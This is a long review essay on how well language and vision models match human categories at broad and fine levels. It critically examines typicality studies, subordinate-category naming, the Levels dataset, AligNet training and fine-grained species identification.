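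The scores of 0.55 and 0.15 don't show that agreement falls as distinctions get finer, because they can't be put on a common scale without a human ceiling for each. The typicality test also doesn't use narrower categories. It mostly compares things like chairs and rugs, which are both at the basic level.

Shani and colleagues also report that the layer best at sorting items into categories tends to be worse than the stored embeddings at ranking each category's members by typicality. BERT's correlation with Rosch's 1975 ratings, for example, falls from 0.28 to 0.15, and that of one CLIP encoder from 0.32 to 0.06. They conclude that anyone who uses these embeddings has to choose between broad categories and nuance. Their detailed results give this much weaker support for other models. On the 1975 ratings, the largest set, the correlation fell in 15 models, rose in 13 and stayed the same in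 two. Most models that generate text agreed very little with people on typicality to begin with.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues think that models and people organize concepts for different ends. On their account, models compress information as tightly as they can, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly. To test this, they gave each way of grouping the items a score, with lower scores being better:

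L = [log₂ n − (1/n) × Σ_c n_c log₂ n_c] + β × (1/n) × Σ_c Σ_(i in c) ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

Here n is the number of items, and n_c is the number of items in cluster c. The embedding of item i is e_i, and ē_c is the average embedding of the items in cluster c. The researchers set β, the weight of the second part, to 1.

The part in square brackets is complexity. It measures, in bits, how much you learn about which item somebody has in mind when you hear its cluster. If eight animals form one cluster, you learn nothing and the complexity is 0. Two clusters of four give 1 bit, and eight clusters of one give 3. The second part is distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. Large clusters keep complexity low, but they usually group dissimilar items, which raises distortion.

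The human categories scored worse than the models' clusters at every number of clusters the researchers tried. Shani and colleagues infer that human concepts sacrifice statistical efficiency for flexibility.

However, the test favours the models' clusters from the start. It uses distances from the models' embeddings even when scoring the human categories. The clusters were also made with k-means, an algorithm that minimizes the same distortion that the score counts.

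Suppose a model's embeddings put four animals on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and trout at 6. K-means makes two clusters, robin with sparrow and penguin with trout. People group the penguin with the other birds, and their similarity judgments would place the four animals at 0, 1, 2 and 6. With the model's distances, the human categories score 4.31 and the model's clusters 1.25, where lower is better. With people's distances, the scores are 1.31 and 3.13. Each grouping looks efficient with the distances it came from. The result therefore mostly shows that people's categories don't follow the model's distances, which was already clear from the imperfect clustering scores.

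Research on colour words used a fairer standard. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes how Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues represented the meanings of colour words in a space of human colour perception. They argued that languages' colour vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off between being simple and being informative. So people's categories can look efficient if the distances between meanings reflect how people see things.

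### Measuring a distance or asking for a rating

The weak typicality correlations don't depend on the efficiency score, but they assume that the distance between a model's stored embeddings for "penguin" and "bird" measures how typical a bird the model judges a penguin to be. This is questionable for models that generate text, because their stored embeddings are only the input to later layers, where much of their information about penguins emerges. Recent models also split many words into pieces (the Llama models use 2.2 pieces per item on average), so an item's stored embedding is often an average of the embeddings of its pieces. However, Shani and colleagues found no link between how models split words and how well they scored.

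They also seem to have calculated one correlation across all the categories in a dataset, which may be a problem. They mark values as low as 0.084 as statistically significant, which takes about 550 items, roughly the whole 1975 set. If "vehicle" happens to lie close to most words and "bird" doesn't, every vehicle will look more typical than every bird, and this will lower the correlation even if the model ranks the birds perfectly. Combining the categories can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, ranked the members of each category separately and again found little agreement on typicality. Their main results come from a very small model, with 270 million parameters.

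In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave models of BERT's generation the words "A robin is a" and measured the probability they assigned to "bird". Across 565 items, these probabilities correlated with Rosch's 1975 ratings at 0.24 to 0.41, and larger models mostly did better. A simple program that counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did about as well as some of the smaller models, so part of the agreement probably reflects common phrases.

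Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, took the most direct approach. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, lists of category members and asked how typical each one was, much as psychologists had asked people. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of Dutch-speaking students, 0.60 with those of older English speakers and 0.64 with those of younger ones. Heyman and Heyman also cite Renner and colleagues, who had reached 0.55 on the younger English speakers' ratings by using a model's embeddings instead of asking it questions. Renner and colleagues had separated the different senses of ambiguous words in the embeddings, so that "orange" the fruit no longer mixed with "orange" the colour.

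| How researchers measured typicality | Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between stored embeddings (Shani and colleagues) | Llama 3 70B | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| Distance between stored embeddings (Shani and colleagues) | Word2Vec | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Probability of a sentence (Misra and colleagues) | BERT, GPT-2 and similar models | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Asking for a rating (Heyman and Heyman) | GPT-3.5 | 0.58 to 0.64 |

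For the Dutch ratings, Heyman and Heyman compared ChatGPT with each of the 28 people who had rated a category. It agreed with the group average slightly less well than a typical person did, but this varied widely between categories. On musical instruments it agreed with the average better than all 28 people did, correlating at 0.92 with their mean ratings. On birds it did worse than all of them, with a correlation of 0.19. Simple embedding distances had reached 0.43 for the same birds, so asking a model for ratings doesn't always match people's ratings better than embeddings do.

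We can't tell from the table whether the method or the model makes the difference, because both vary. Comparing methods within one model is more informative. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also studied Llama 3 70B in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, but they took its embeddings from a different task. They showed the model a series of descriptions, each followed by the right word ("Earth's natural satellite", then "moon"), and then a new description without its word. The embedding was the internal state from which the model produced its answer.

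These embeddings contained a lot of structure within categories. The researchers used them to rank the members of a category by one feature at a time, such as animals by speed. Across 52 such rankings, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. The embeddings also placed 90.6 per cent of objects in the right broad category. They did less well on the odd-one-out task, matching 52.4 per cent of people's choices. The ceiling was 67.7 per cent, so they covered about 56 per cent of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Many of the errors concerned colour and texture, which people could see in the photographs but the model could not.

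Much of the gap that Shani and colleagues found therefore comes from how they measured typicality, and Llama 3 70B evidently contains more structure within categories than its stored embeddings show. The comparison is imperfect because speed and typicality are different properties, and a description gives the model more information than a single word does.

A close match between models' ratings and people's is also weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. The ratings that Heyman and Heyman used had been in print for years, so ChatGPT could have learned some of them from its training text, although its poor result on birds suggests that it wasn't simply reproducing them. Models may also match people's ratings of individual items but differ on which items are similar to one another. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026),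 models' ratings of sentences were fairly close to people's, but the pattern of similarities among the sentences was much less so.

People also use typicality to reason. They are more likely to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property if told that robins have it than if told that penguins do. Misra and colleagues tested language models for this pattern with invented words, measuring how much more probable "All birds can dax" became after "Robins can dax". The models matched people only modestly. They also tended to repeat "can dax" whatever category came next, so the researchers had to correct for that. The models were small by today's standards, but this test is closer than a rating to how people use concepts.

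### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* reports the most direct test of whether agreement falls at the subordinate level, which covers kinds of dog or kinds of chair. The researchers asked 365 Italian speakers to list as many kinds as they could of everyday things such as dogs, firs and dressers. Each person saw 15 or 16 of the 187 categories. The researchers kept the 1,696 answers that at least a tenth of participants had given, including 31 kinds of dog but only one kind of sunflower.

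Eight models did the same task. The researchers counted a model's answer as valid if the phrase occurred at least once in a large collection of Italian text. They also compared the five kinds that people produced most readily with the five that each model produced most readily. In a separate test, they gave each model a list of up to ten human answers and checked whether it assigned the right category a higher probability than the alternatives, first among the 187 basic-level categories and then among 12 superordinate ones.

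| Model | Valid answers | Overlap with people's top five | Right basic-level category | Right superordinate category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 21% | 95% | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74% | 19% | 98% | 57% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 69% | 24% | 95% | 46% |
| Idefics2 8B | 69% | 10% | 94% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 14% | 84% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 20% | 96% | 63% |
| LLaVA 7B | 57% | 15% | 93% | 59% |
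| Mistral 7B | 53% | 13% | 89% | 59% |

(The paper's text gives LLaVA only 44 per cent valid answers.)

Many of the invalid answers were invented subtypes that imitated real ones. After "Douglas fir", Llama 3.1 70B listed a "white Scotch fir" and a "red California fir". It also changed the five-armed candelabrum into a 13-armed one and invented a geranium with rosemary leaves. But it was also marked down for "hallway dresser", which is easy to understand but isn't an established kind of dresser. The check could also err by accepting wrong answers. One answer for kinds of foot was the Italian for "pig's foot", a common phrase that means a crowbar.

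Some of the mismatch arose because a model named more real kinds of things than the participants did. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, named 26 real kinds of orchid, while people named five. But models and people both did best on foods and worst on plants. The models' answers were valid 85 per cent of the time for foods and 52 per cent for plants, and people named the most kinds of food and the fewest kinds of plant.

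The study had no second group of Italians to show how well people would match one another, so it is hard to tell whether an overlap of at most 24 per cent is poor. Even the same people's answers gave somewhat different results depending on the scoring. The kind that the most people named was also the one that came most readily to mind in only 77 per cent of categories. A model can also miss people's top answers without misunderstanding the category. For dogs, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Mistral NeMo replaced the dachshund and chihuahua with two other breeds, the beagle and husky.

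The category test comes closest here to asking the same question at two levels, and its result goes against the worry that models match people only on broad categories. All eight models did much better at the basic level than at the broader one, even though they had 187 options to choose from instead of 12. However, a model could often find the basic-level category by matching words. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree" contains the word for "fir". The result is therefore weak evidence that models understand narrow categories better than broad ones, but it doesn't show that they understand narrow ones worse.

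The last test was about typicality within these basic-level categories. For each category, the researchers took the kinds that came to people's minds most and least readily, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "X is a type of Y" when X was the first of these. Guessing would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right for 73 per cent of categories in which people had named up to five kinds, 68 per cent of those with six to ten, and 61 per cent of larger ones. Several smaller models scored below 50 per cent on the largest categories. Models did better when people showed a clearer difference between the two kinds, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the human order. The models couldn't have memorized the human answers, because the researchers hadn't released them before.

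### What newer models do

These eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and most were trained mainly on English. The researchers left out GPT models because they couldn't get the sentence probabilities they needed, and Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models because they needed access to the embeddings. Nobody appears to have repeated the Italian study with current frontier models, so the most recent evidence comes from related tests.

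In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the answers to build a map of 128 objects for each model and compared it with a map built from people's choices. The strongest predictor of agreement was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This fits the idea that many models contain more information about similarity than their answers readily show. Some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.4 far outscored them on standard tests. Like the THINGS triplets, these questions mostly tested coarse distinctions, but they also showed that models agreed with people more about typical objects than about unusual ones.

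Recent models often come close to people when rating the features of things. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-72B rated how common a feature is in a category and how strongly the feature indicates that category. Its ratings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 with people's, while the weakest models' correlations were below 0.4. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that frontier models' ratings of abstract words also came close to the human ceiling, but the same models matched people much less well when asked to list a word's properties themselves.

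Models also give much less varied answers than a group of people when asked to name a member of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each category and compared their answers with the first answers that US students had given around 2004. When asked for a tree, models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for students. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of students but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Yet 92 per cent of the models' answers were ones that some person had also given. The models can produce typical examples, but they give the most typical one far more often than people do.

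Knowing when a member of a category stops behaving like the others is harder still. People know that aeroplanes are fast, that red aeroplanes are just as fast and that aeroplanes with broken engines are not. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether open models adjust in the same way, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature. They measured how close a word such as "fast" came to being the model's most probable next word. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details such as colour, with success rising from 71 to about 95 per cent. But models of every size struggled with details that weaken the link between category and feature, such as a broken engine.

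When the added detail strengthened the link, the smallest model usually gave "fast" a higher probability after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are", as Mun and colleagues expected. Strangely, the largest model did so only about half of the time. They suspect that large models have memorized the plain statement. Another reason may be that these models had no instruction tuning and were only continuing a text. Someone who has just mentioned an airplane's strong engines may go on to say something less obvious than that it is fast, so a model can give "fast" a lower probability there without misunderstanding airplanes.

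## Do vision models show the same pattern, or the reverse?

Some researchers report the opposite of premise 1 for vision models. In a study published in *Nature* in November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that these models capture "local" similarity, such as that among dog breeds, but often miss "global" relations between things that look different. For example, a vision model may place dogs and fish far apart even though both are animals.

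*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), by two members of the team, illustrates this with photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour. Similarly, a standard image classifier places lizards close to some plants and fruits, which share their texture, colour or background.

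### The Levels dataset

Muttenthaler and colleagues' dataset, Levels, contains odd-one-out judgments from 473 people on coarse, fine and class-boundary triplets. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories. Many of those categories are dog breeds or bird species, so the researchers first merged ImageNet's categories into 717 broader ones, such as "dog", to stop dogs and birds from dominating the test. A coarse triplet shows photographs from three of these broader categories, such as a dog, a fish and a chair, and a class-boundary triplet shows two photographs from one category and one from another.

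To make a fine triplet from a category such as "dog", Muttenthaler and colleagues picked one breed at random and took all three photographs from it. A person might therefore see three beagles and have to decide which photograph differs most from the others, perhaps by the dog's pose or colour. As the researchers describe their sampling, no triplet compares a beagle with a terrier and a spaniel. Levels therefore doesn't test similarity among dog breeds, although the paper gives that as an example of what models do well.

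The class-boundary triplets are easier than they sound. Two of the photographs share a category and the third comes from a randomly chosen one, so two beagles are more likely to appear with a teapot than with a wolf. People answered these triplets in about two seconds and the other triplets in slightly more than three.

The *Nature* article reports that models without extra training matched people on 36.09 to 57.38 per cent of coarse triplets, compared with a human ceiling of 61.92 per cent. On fine triplets, all but one model scored 46.04 to 57.72 per cent. The exception scored 62.92, and the ceiling was 65.92. On class-boundary triplets, the models scored 70.37 to 93.67 per cent, and the ceiling was 89.21. The supplement also lists a larger classifier, ViT-L, that scored below the coarse and fine ranges given here.

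These scores are easier to compare as shares of the distance from chance to the ceiling. ViT-B, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, does much worse on coarse triplets than on fine ones. It covers (36.1 − 33.3) / (61.9 − 33.3), or about 10 per cent, of the distance on coarse triplets and (46.0 − 33.3) / (65.9 − 33.3), or about 39 per cent, on fine ones. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, does somewhat worse on fine triplets, covering 75 per cent of the distance compared with 84 per cent on coarse ones.

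The table gives the scores that Muttenthaler and colleagues report for each model. The figures in brackets put each score on a scale where chance is 0 per cent and the ceiling is 100 per cent. A model can exceed 100 per cent because the researchers scored models against the majority answer.

| Model | Training | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1,000 labels | 35.5% (7%) | 40.8% (23%) | 93.7% (108%) |
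| ViT-B | 1,000 labels | 36.1% (10%) | 46.0% (39%) | 88.7% (99%) |
| ViT-S | 1,000 labels | 40.1% (24%) | 51.3% (55%) | 92.2% (105%) |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0% (34%) | 49.4% (49%) | 70.4% (66%) |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 46.9% (47%) | 53.4% (62%) | 82.0% (87%) |
| DINOv1 | Images without labels | 52.4% (67%) | 62.9% (91%) | 90.1% (102%) |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 57.4% (84%) | 57.7% (75%) | 89.7% (101%) |
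| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Text, images and more | 55.0% (76%) | 58.8% (78%) | 89.2% (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text, images and more | 61.3% (98%) | 61.3% (86%) | 89.9% (101%) |

Six of the seven vision models did worse on coarse triplets than on fine ones, and the gap was widest for the classifiers and DINOv1. This supports the claim that vision models are weakest on broad relations, but it doesn't show that they are good at local ones. The researchers call most of the fine scores poor, and even on fine triplets, ViT-L covers less than a quarter of the distance to the ceiling.

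The last two rows are Google models that work with both text and images, and Google has since replaced both. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed them the three photographs in sequence and asked which was least similar to the others. They describe both models as especially weak on coarse triplets, but that is relative to their own retrained models. Compared with people, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost at the ceiling on coarse triplets and a little further below it on fine ones. Its raw scores on the two were identical, so the gap is there only because the ceiling is higher for fine triplets.

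An older set of ratings also gives mixed results. Peterson and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10. Some pairs mixed broad categories, while others stayed within one, such as animals, fruits or furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues correlated these ratings with each model's similarity scores. ViT-B had a correlation of 0.09 for the mixed pairs and 0.23 within categories, and DINOv1 had 0.30 and 0.47. SigLIP did better on the mixed pairs, with 0.39 against 0.33, although it had done worse on the coarse triplets in Levels. The researchers don't give a human ceiling for these ratings, so small differences between the mixed and within-category correlations mean little.

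### AligNet

If models lack the broad relations, it should be possible to teach them those relations. THINGS contains millions of human choices, but they cover few images, and Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model trained directly on these choices would soon overfit to those images and lose many of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a three-step method they call AligNet.

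The first step is to make a "teacher" that imitates human judgments. The researchers took a large version of SigLIP, left the network unchanged, and learned only a linear transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the original embedding of an image and W and b are fitted to the human choices in THINGS. They also penalized W for doing much more than rescaling the embeddings, to keep neighbouring images close together. The teacher learned which answer people were likely to choose for a triplet and how divided they were likely to be. The transformation raised SigLIP's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, close to the ceiling of 66.7.

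In the second step, the teacher produced a much larger set of artificial judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the ImageNet photographs through it and sorted the resulting embeddings into 500 clusters. They then made ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher assigned each of the three pairs a probability of being the most similar.

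The third step trains other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the penalty for a triplet is

Σ p × ln(p / q)

summed over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and the cat a probability of 0.8 of being the most similar pair, and each of the other two pairs 0.1. A student that gives 0.8 to the fox and the starfish instead, and 0.1 to each of the other pairs, has a penalty of about 1.46. If it rates all three pairs as equally likely, the penalty is about 0.46, and if it matches the teacher exactly, the penalty is zero. A second penalty discourages the student from moving far from its original weights, the numbers it learned in its first training.

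Agreement rose most on the coarse triplets. After AligNet, all seven vision models scored above the human ceiling on coarse triplets (65.7 to 68.6 per cent, against a ceiling of 61.9) and on class-boundary triplets (93 or 94 per cent). On fine triplets they scored 58.9 to 62.9 per cent, below the ceiling of 65.9. ViT-B had been weaker on coarse triplets than on fine ones, but it now covered 120 per cent of the distance from chance to the ceiling on coarse triplets and only 82 per cent on fine ones.

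Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised that fine agreement improved at all, because the human choices in THINGS are about different kinds of object. They suggest that the students combined people's broad relations with local structure already present in the teacher. A control experiment helps to separate the two. The researchers also trained students to copy the teacher before it had learned anything from THINGS. The scores below show how often three of these models agreed with people, in per cent:

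| Triplets and model | Original | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Coarse, DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| Coarse, DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| Fine, ViT-B | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| Fine, DINOv1 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Fine, DINOv2 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |

ViT-B gained 14 points on fine triplets, and 11 of them came from copying a better model without any new human judgments. Copying the unadjusted teacher made DINOv2 worse at both levels, so its improvement depended on the human data. DINOv1, which had the best fine-triplet score of the original models, finished with the same score. The human judgments in THINGS therefore helped much more with broad relations than with fine ones.

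The retrained models also became uncertain about the same coarse triplets as people. People take longer to answer when a triplet is hard, so the researchers compared response times with how evenly each model divided its probability among the possible answers. For coarse triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards.

Learning broad relations mostly didn't make the models worse at telling similar things apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten sets of images, including bird and flower species, giving them one labelled example of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On a set of pet photographs, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

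### Training on eight classes instead of a thousand

AligNet adds human judgments to an already trained model. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, asked whether a network could learn human-like similarities without such judgments, just by training on broader categories.

They began by running all the ImageNet photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP, and finding the direction in which its embeddings varied most. With CLIP, this direction roughly separates natural things from manufactured ones. They split the images in half along it, then split them again along the direction with the next most variation, making four classes. Each further direction doubled the number of classes, until there were 64. Then they trained new networks from scratch to predict these labels, and others to predict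 ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories. Networks of the same design differed only in the labels they were trained on. They used the existing network only to assign the labels.

Mehta and Bonner measured agreement by using representational similarity analysis to compare each network with an embedding fitted to the human choices in THINGS. Networks trained on only two classes matched people better than the 1,000-class network did. Agreement rose further with four and eight classes, then levelled off. The eight-class network did better than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Even when it was trained on only about 10,000 images, roughly one per cent of the total, it matched people better than the full 1,000-class network.

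The new networks may match people partly because of CLIP, since their labels record which side of CLIP's main divisions an image falls on and so carry some of what CLIP has learned. To test this, Mehta and Bonner defined eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes also matched people better than the 1,000-class network, though not quite as well as the one with CLIP's labels. Broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, also worked when there were at least ten of them. But the classes have to be sensible. When the researchers divided images by their raw pixels, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness, the trained networks matched recordings from human and macaque brains much less well.

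These results fit those for ViT-B in Levels. Training directly rewards a network for placing a lizard nearer to a fish than to a cucumber if the lizard and the fish share a label, but not if the network has to predict 1,000 separate labels and all three have different ones.

But the human judgments in this study compare different kinds of object from THINGS, such as a gorilla, an engine and asparagus. The network's score mostly depends on whether it places these as far apart as people do, and would hardly change if the network couldn't tell one kind of gorilla from another. Mehta and Bonner also break the results down by object. The eight-class network did better for 82 per cent of the objects, and its average agreement was higher in each of the ten broad groups they compared. These breakdowns don't test fine distinctions either, because the score for "gorilla" depends on its similarity to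 every other object in the test, and most of those aren't animals.

The eight-class network could well be worse than the 1,000-class one at fine distinctions. If beagles and terriers share a label, its training doesn't reward it for telling them apart. Mehta and Bonner accept that people need more than a handful of broad distinctions to recognize specific things, and they suggest training networks on broad classes first and finer ones later.

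### Errors that stay inside the right category

An average score treats all disagreements as equal, but some are much worse than others. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, which may still drive safely if it mistakes a truck for a bus, because drivers treat both in much the same way, but can crash if it mistakes a truck for the sky. They therefore ask whether the things a model confuses share a category that people recognize, such as vehicles.

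The method starts with a hierarchy of human categories and the probabilities a model gives to the narrowest ones. The probability of a broader category is the sum of the probabilities of the narrowest categories under it. Suppose a model gives an image a 60 per cent chance of showing an oak, 20 per cent for a maple and 20 per cent for a pine. The probability of "tree" is then 100 per cent. Another model might split its probability in the same way between an elephant, a mushroom and a chair. Its probability stays split at the broader level because the three belong to different categories there.

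To measure the difference, Boggust and colleagues use entropy, which is zero when a model is certain and rises as it spreads its probability more evenly:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

For a split of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the entropy H is 1.37 bits. In the first case it falls to zero at the level of "tree", and in the second it stays at 1.37. The drop in entropy from one level to the next measures how much of the model's confusion the human category accounts for.

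They tested this on a small image classifier with 67.7 per cent accuracy. It was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. For nearly half of the images, the classifier was confident of a single class or broader category, and these images accounted for only 18 per cent of its mistakes. Half of all its mistakes were on images where it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. So most of its errors weren't confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. It did much better on pictures of people, where merging baby, boy, girl, man and woman into "people" removed 74 per cent of its uncertainty among those classes.

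This is evidence against the idea that networks get broad categories right and fail only on the details. The evidence is limited, though, because the photographs are only 32 pixels wide and the study doesn't include people's guesses about the same images. People, too, might hesitate between unrelated things in such blurry pictures.

The hierarchy may also be a poor guide to how people see things. In one example, the classifier split its prediction among shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals, so the method treats this as partly a confusion between broad categories. But many people would consider it an easy mistake to make from a small photograph. Boggust and colleagues suggest using a hierarchy based on appearance if that is what matters for the task.

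An error can be serious even when it stays inside the right category. A baby and a man are both people, but confusing them would matter a great deal in a system that recommends doses of medicine. Errors within a category are milder only when its members call for similar treatment.

### What this means for premise 1

Premise 1 is false as a general rule about neural networks. In Levels, the standard classifiers come much closer to human agreement when comparing photographs of one kind of thing than when comparing different kinds. Agreement also doesn't change steadily from broad to narrow distinctions. ViT-B is close to chance on the coarse triplets, reaches the human ceiling on the class-boundary ones, and falls well below it on the fine ones.

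A weaker version of the premise could still be true of better models. DINOv2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two that agreed with people most on coarse triplets, were both further from the ceiling on fine ones. After AligNet, all seven vision models scored above the ceiling on coarse triplets and below it on fine ones. This may be partly because researchers can correct a model's broad relations using THINGS, which has millions of human judgments about different objects, but have no comparable collection for breeds of dog or species of sparrow.

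Such judgments would also provide the test missing here. Researchers could show people and models a beagle, a foxhound and a spaniel, and compare the results with those for a dog, a fish and a chair. They would need separate human ceilings for dog experts and non-experts, since many of the non-experts would be guessing about the foxhound.

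## Do models draw fine distinctions like novices, like experts, or like neither?

A model that disagrees with most people about a foxhound may be worse or better than they are at telling breeds apart. A novice-like model recognizes dogs reliably but confuses similar breeds, and it improves with training on the differences. An expert-like model distinguishes foxhounds from beagles the way dog experts do when tested. A model could also divide dogs differently from both novices and experts. It might sort them by the grass in the background of the photos, which would be a flaw, or by a real difference that no breeder has noticed.

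Scoring models against breed labels doesn't separate these cases, because a model that sorts by grass and a model that has found something new would both be marked equally wrong. We also need to know what kind of mistakes a model makes and whether its own categories are useful.

### Naming things as an expert would

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models name things at the same level of generality as people. They used Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, and Molmo 7B-D, two open vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They gave the models 50 photographs from each of 565 everyday categories, such as acorn, antelope and anchor, and asked them to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

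Llama's answers contained the expected basic-level name 60 per cent of the time and Molmo's 52 per cent. Sawyer and colleagues treat anything above 50 per cent as a human-like preference for the basic level. This threshold is low, since the students Rosch tested used basic-level names almost 99 per cent of the time. The count is also crude. It doesn't distinguish whether an answer without the expected word is broader, narrower, a synonym or wrong, and it would treat "kitchen chair" as basic-level because it contains "chair". The study also didn't have people describe the same photographs.

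Both models used the basic-level name slightly more often for living things than for non-living things. The paper's counts give 63 and 59 per cent for Llama, and 54 and 51 per cent for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues see the same pattern in people, who tend to use narrower names more often for non-living things. The paper's test statistics are several times too large for these counts. When they are recalculated, the differences are still unlikely to be due to chance, but only if you treat every photograph as independent. A model that usually wrote "plane" instead of "airplane" could fail to match the basic-level name on nearly all 50 photographs in that category, so a few categories may account for much of the difference.

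The researchers then told the models to name the kind of expert who would study the object, claim to be one, and describe the object in that role. Basic-level names became less common, falling from 60 to 54 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 49 per cent for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models show the same effect of expertise as people. But the researchers didn't check whether the other answers were narrower, or correct. They also limited every answer to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models used some of these to announce their expertise.

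A prompt can't give a model knowledge it lacks. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) asked the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision to name the species of birds in photographs, and it was right 4.6 per cent of the time. If told to act as an ornithologist, such a model may well use more species names, but most of them will probably be wrong.

Models could produce the results of Sawyer and colleagues without sharing people's concepts. People who write captions mostly write "dog", and people who write as experts use narrower names. A model that has learned which words go with which style would produce the same pattern. Sawyer and colleagues measured only naming, whereas Tanaka and Taylor also tested what their experts knew and how fast they recognized narrow categories.

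### From ImageNet to bird species

Image classifiers had overtaken people on some fine distinctions by 2022. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a trained annotator labelled 1,500 images and beat the best classifier by about 1.7 percentage points. Most human errors involved fine-grained categories or categories the annotator didn't know were available. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), two models scored higher overall than the best human labeller, who was right on 99.0 per cent of objects but only 95.4 per cent of organisms. The human was still slightly ahead on objects, so the models' lead came from organisms, which include ImageNet's many dog breeds.

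Those classifiers had trained on labelled examples of every category in the test. Vision-language models usually lack such training and do much worse. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models photographs of organisms from ten groups and asked for each organism's place in the biological taxonomy, from phylum (the broadest) to scientific name. They compared the models with BioCLIP-2, a specialist system for identifying organisms, and with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

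| Level | Most common answer | Average of 18 models | BioCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 50.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Class | 10.0% | 54.5% | 87.4% |
| Family | 6.0% | 38.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 3.5% | 24.7% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 0.1% | 12.3% | 54.4% |

The phylum score is inflated because half of the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. The models cover 45 per cent of the distance between the simple rule's score and a perfect score for phylum, 49 per cent for class, 34 for family, 22 for genus and 12 for scientific name. BioCLIP-2's score falls much less, but its training data included the collection the photographs came from, and it chose from a list while the other models had to produce the name.

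The study has no human comparison, so its support for premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Few people could give the scientific name of a random beetle or moss, so lay people's accuracy might fall even faster than the models'.

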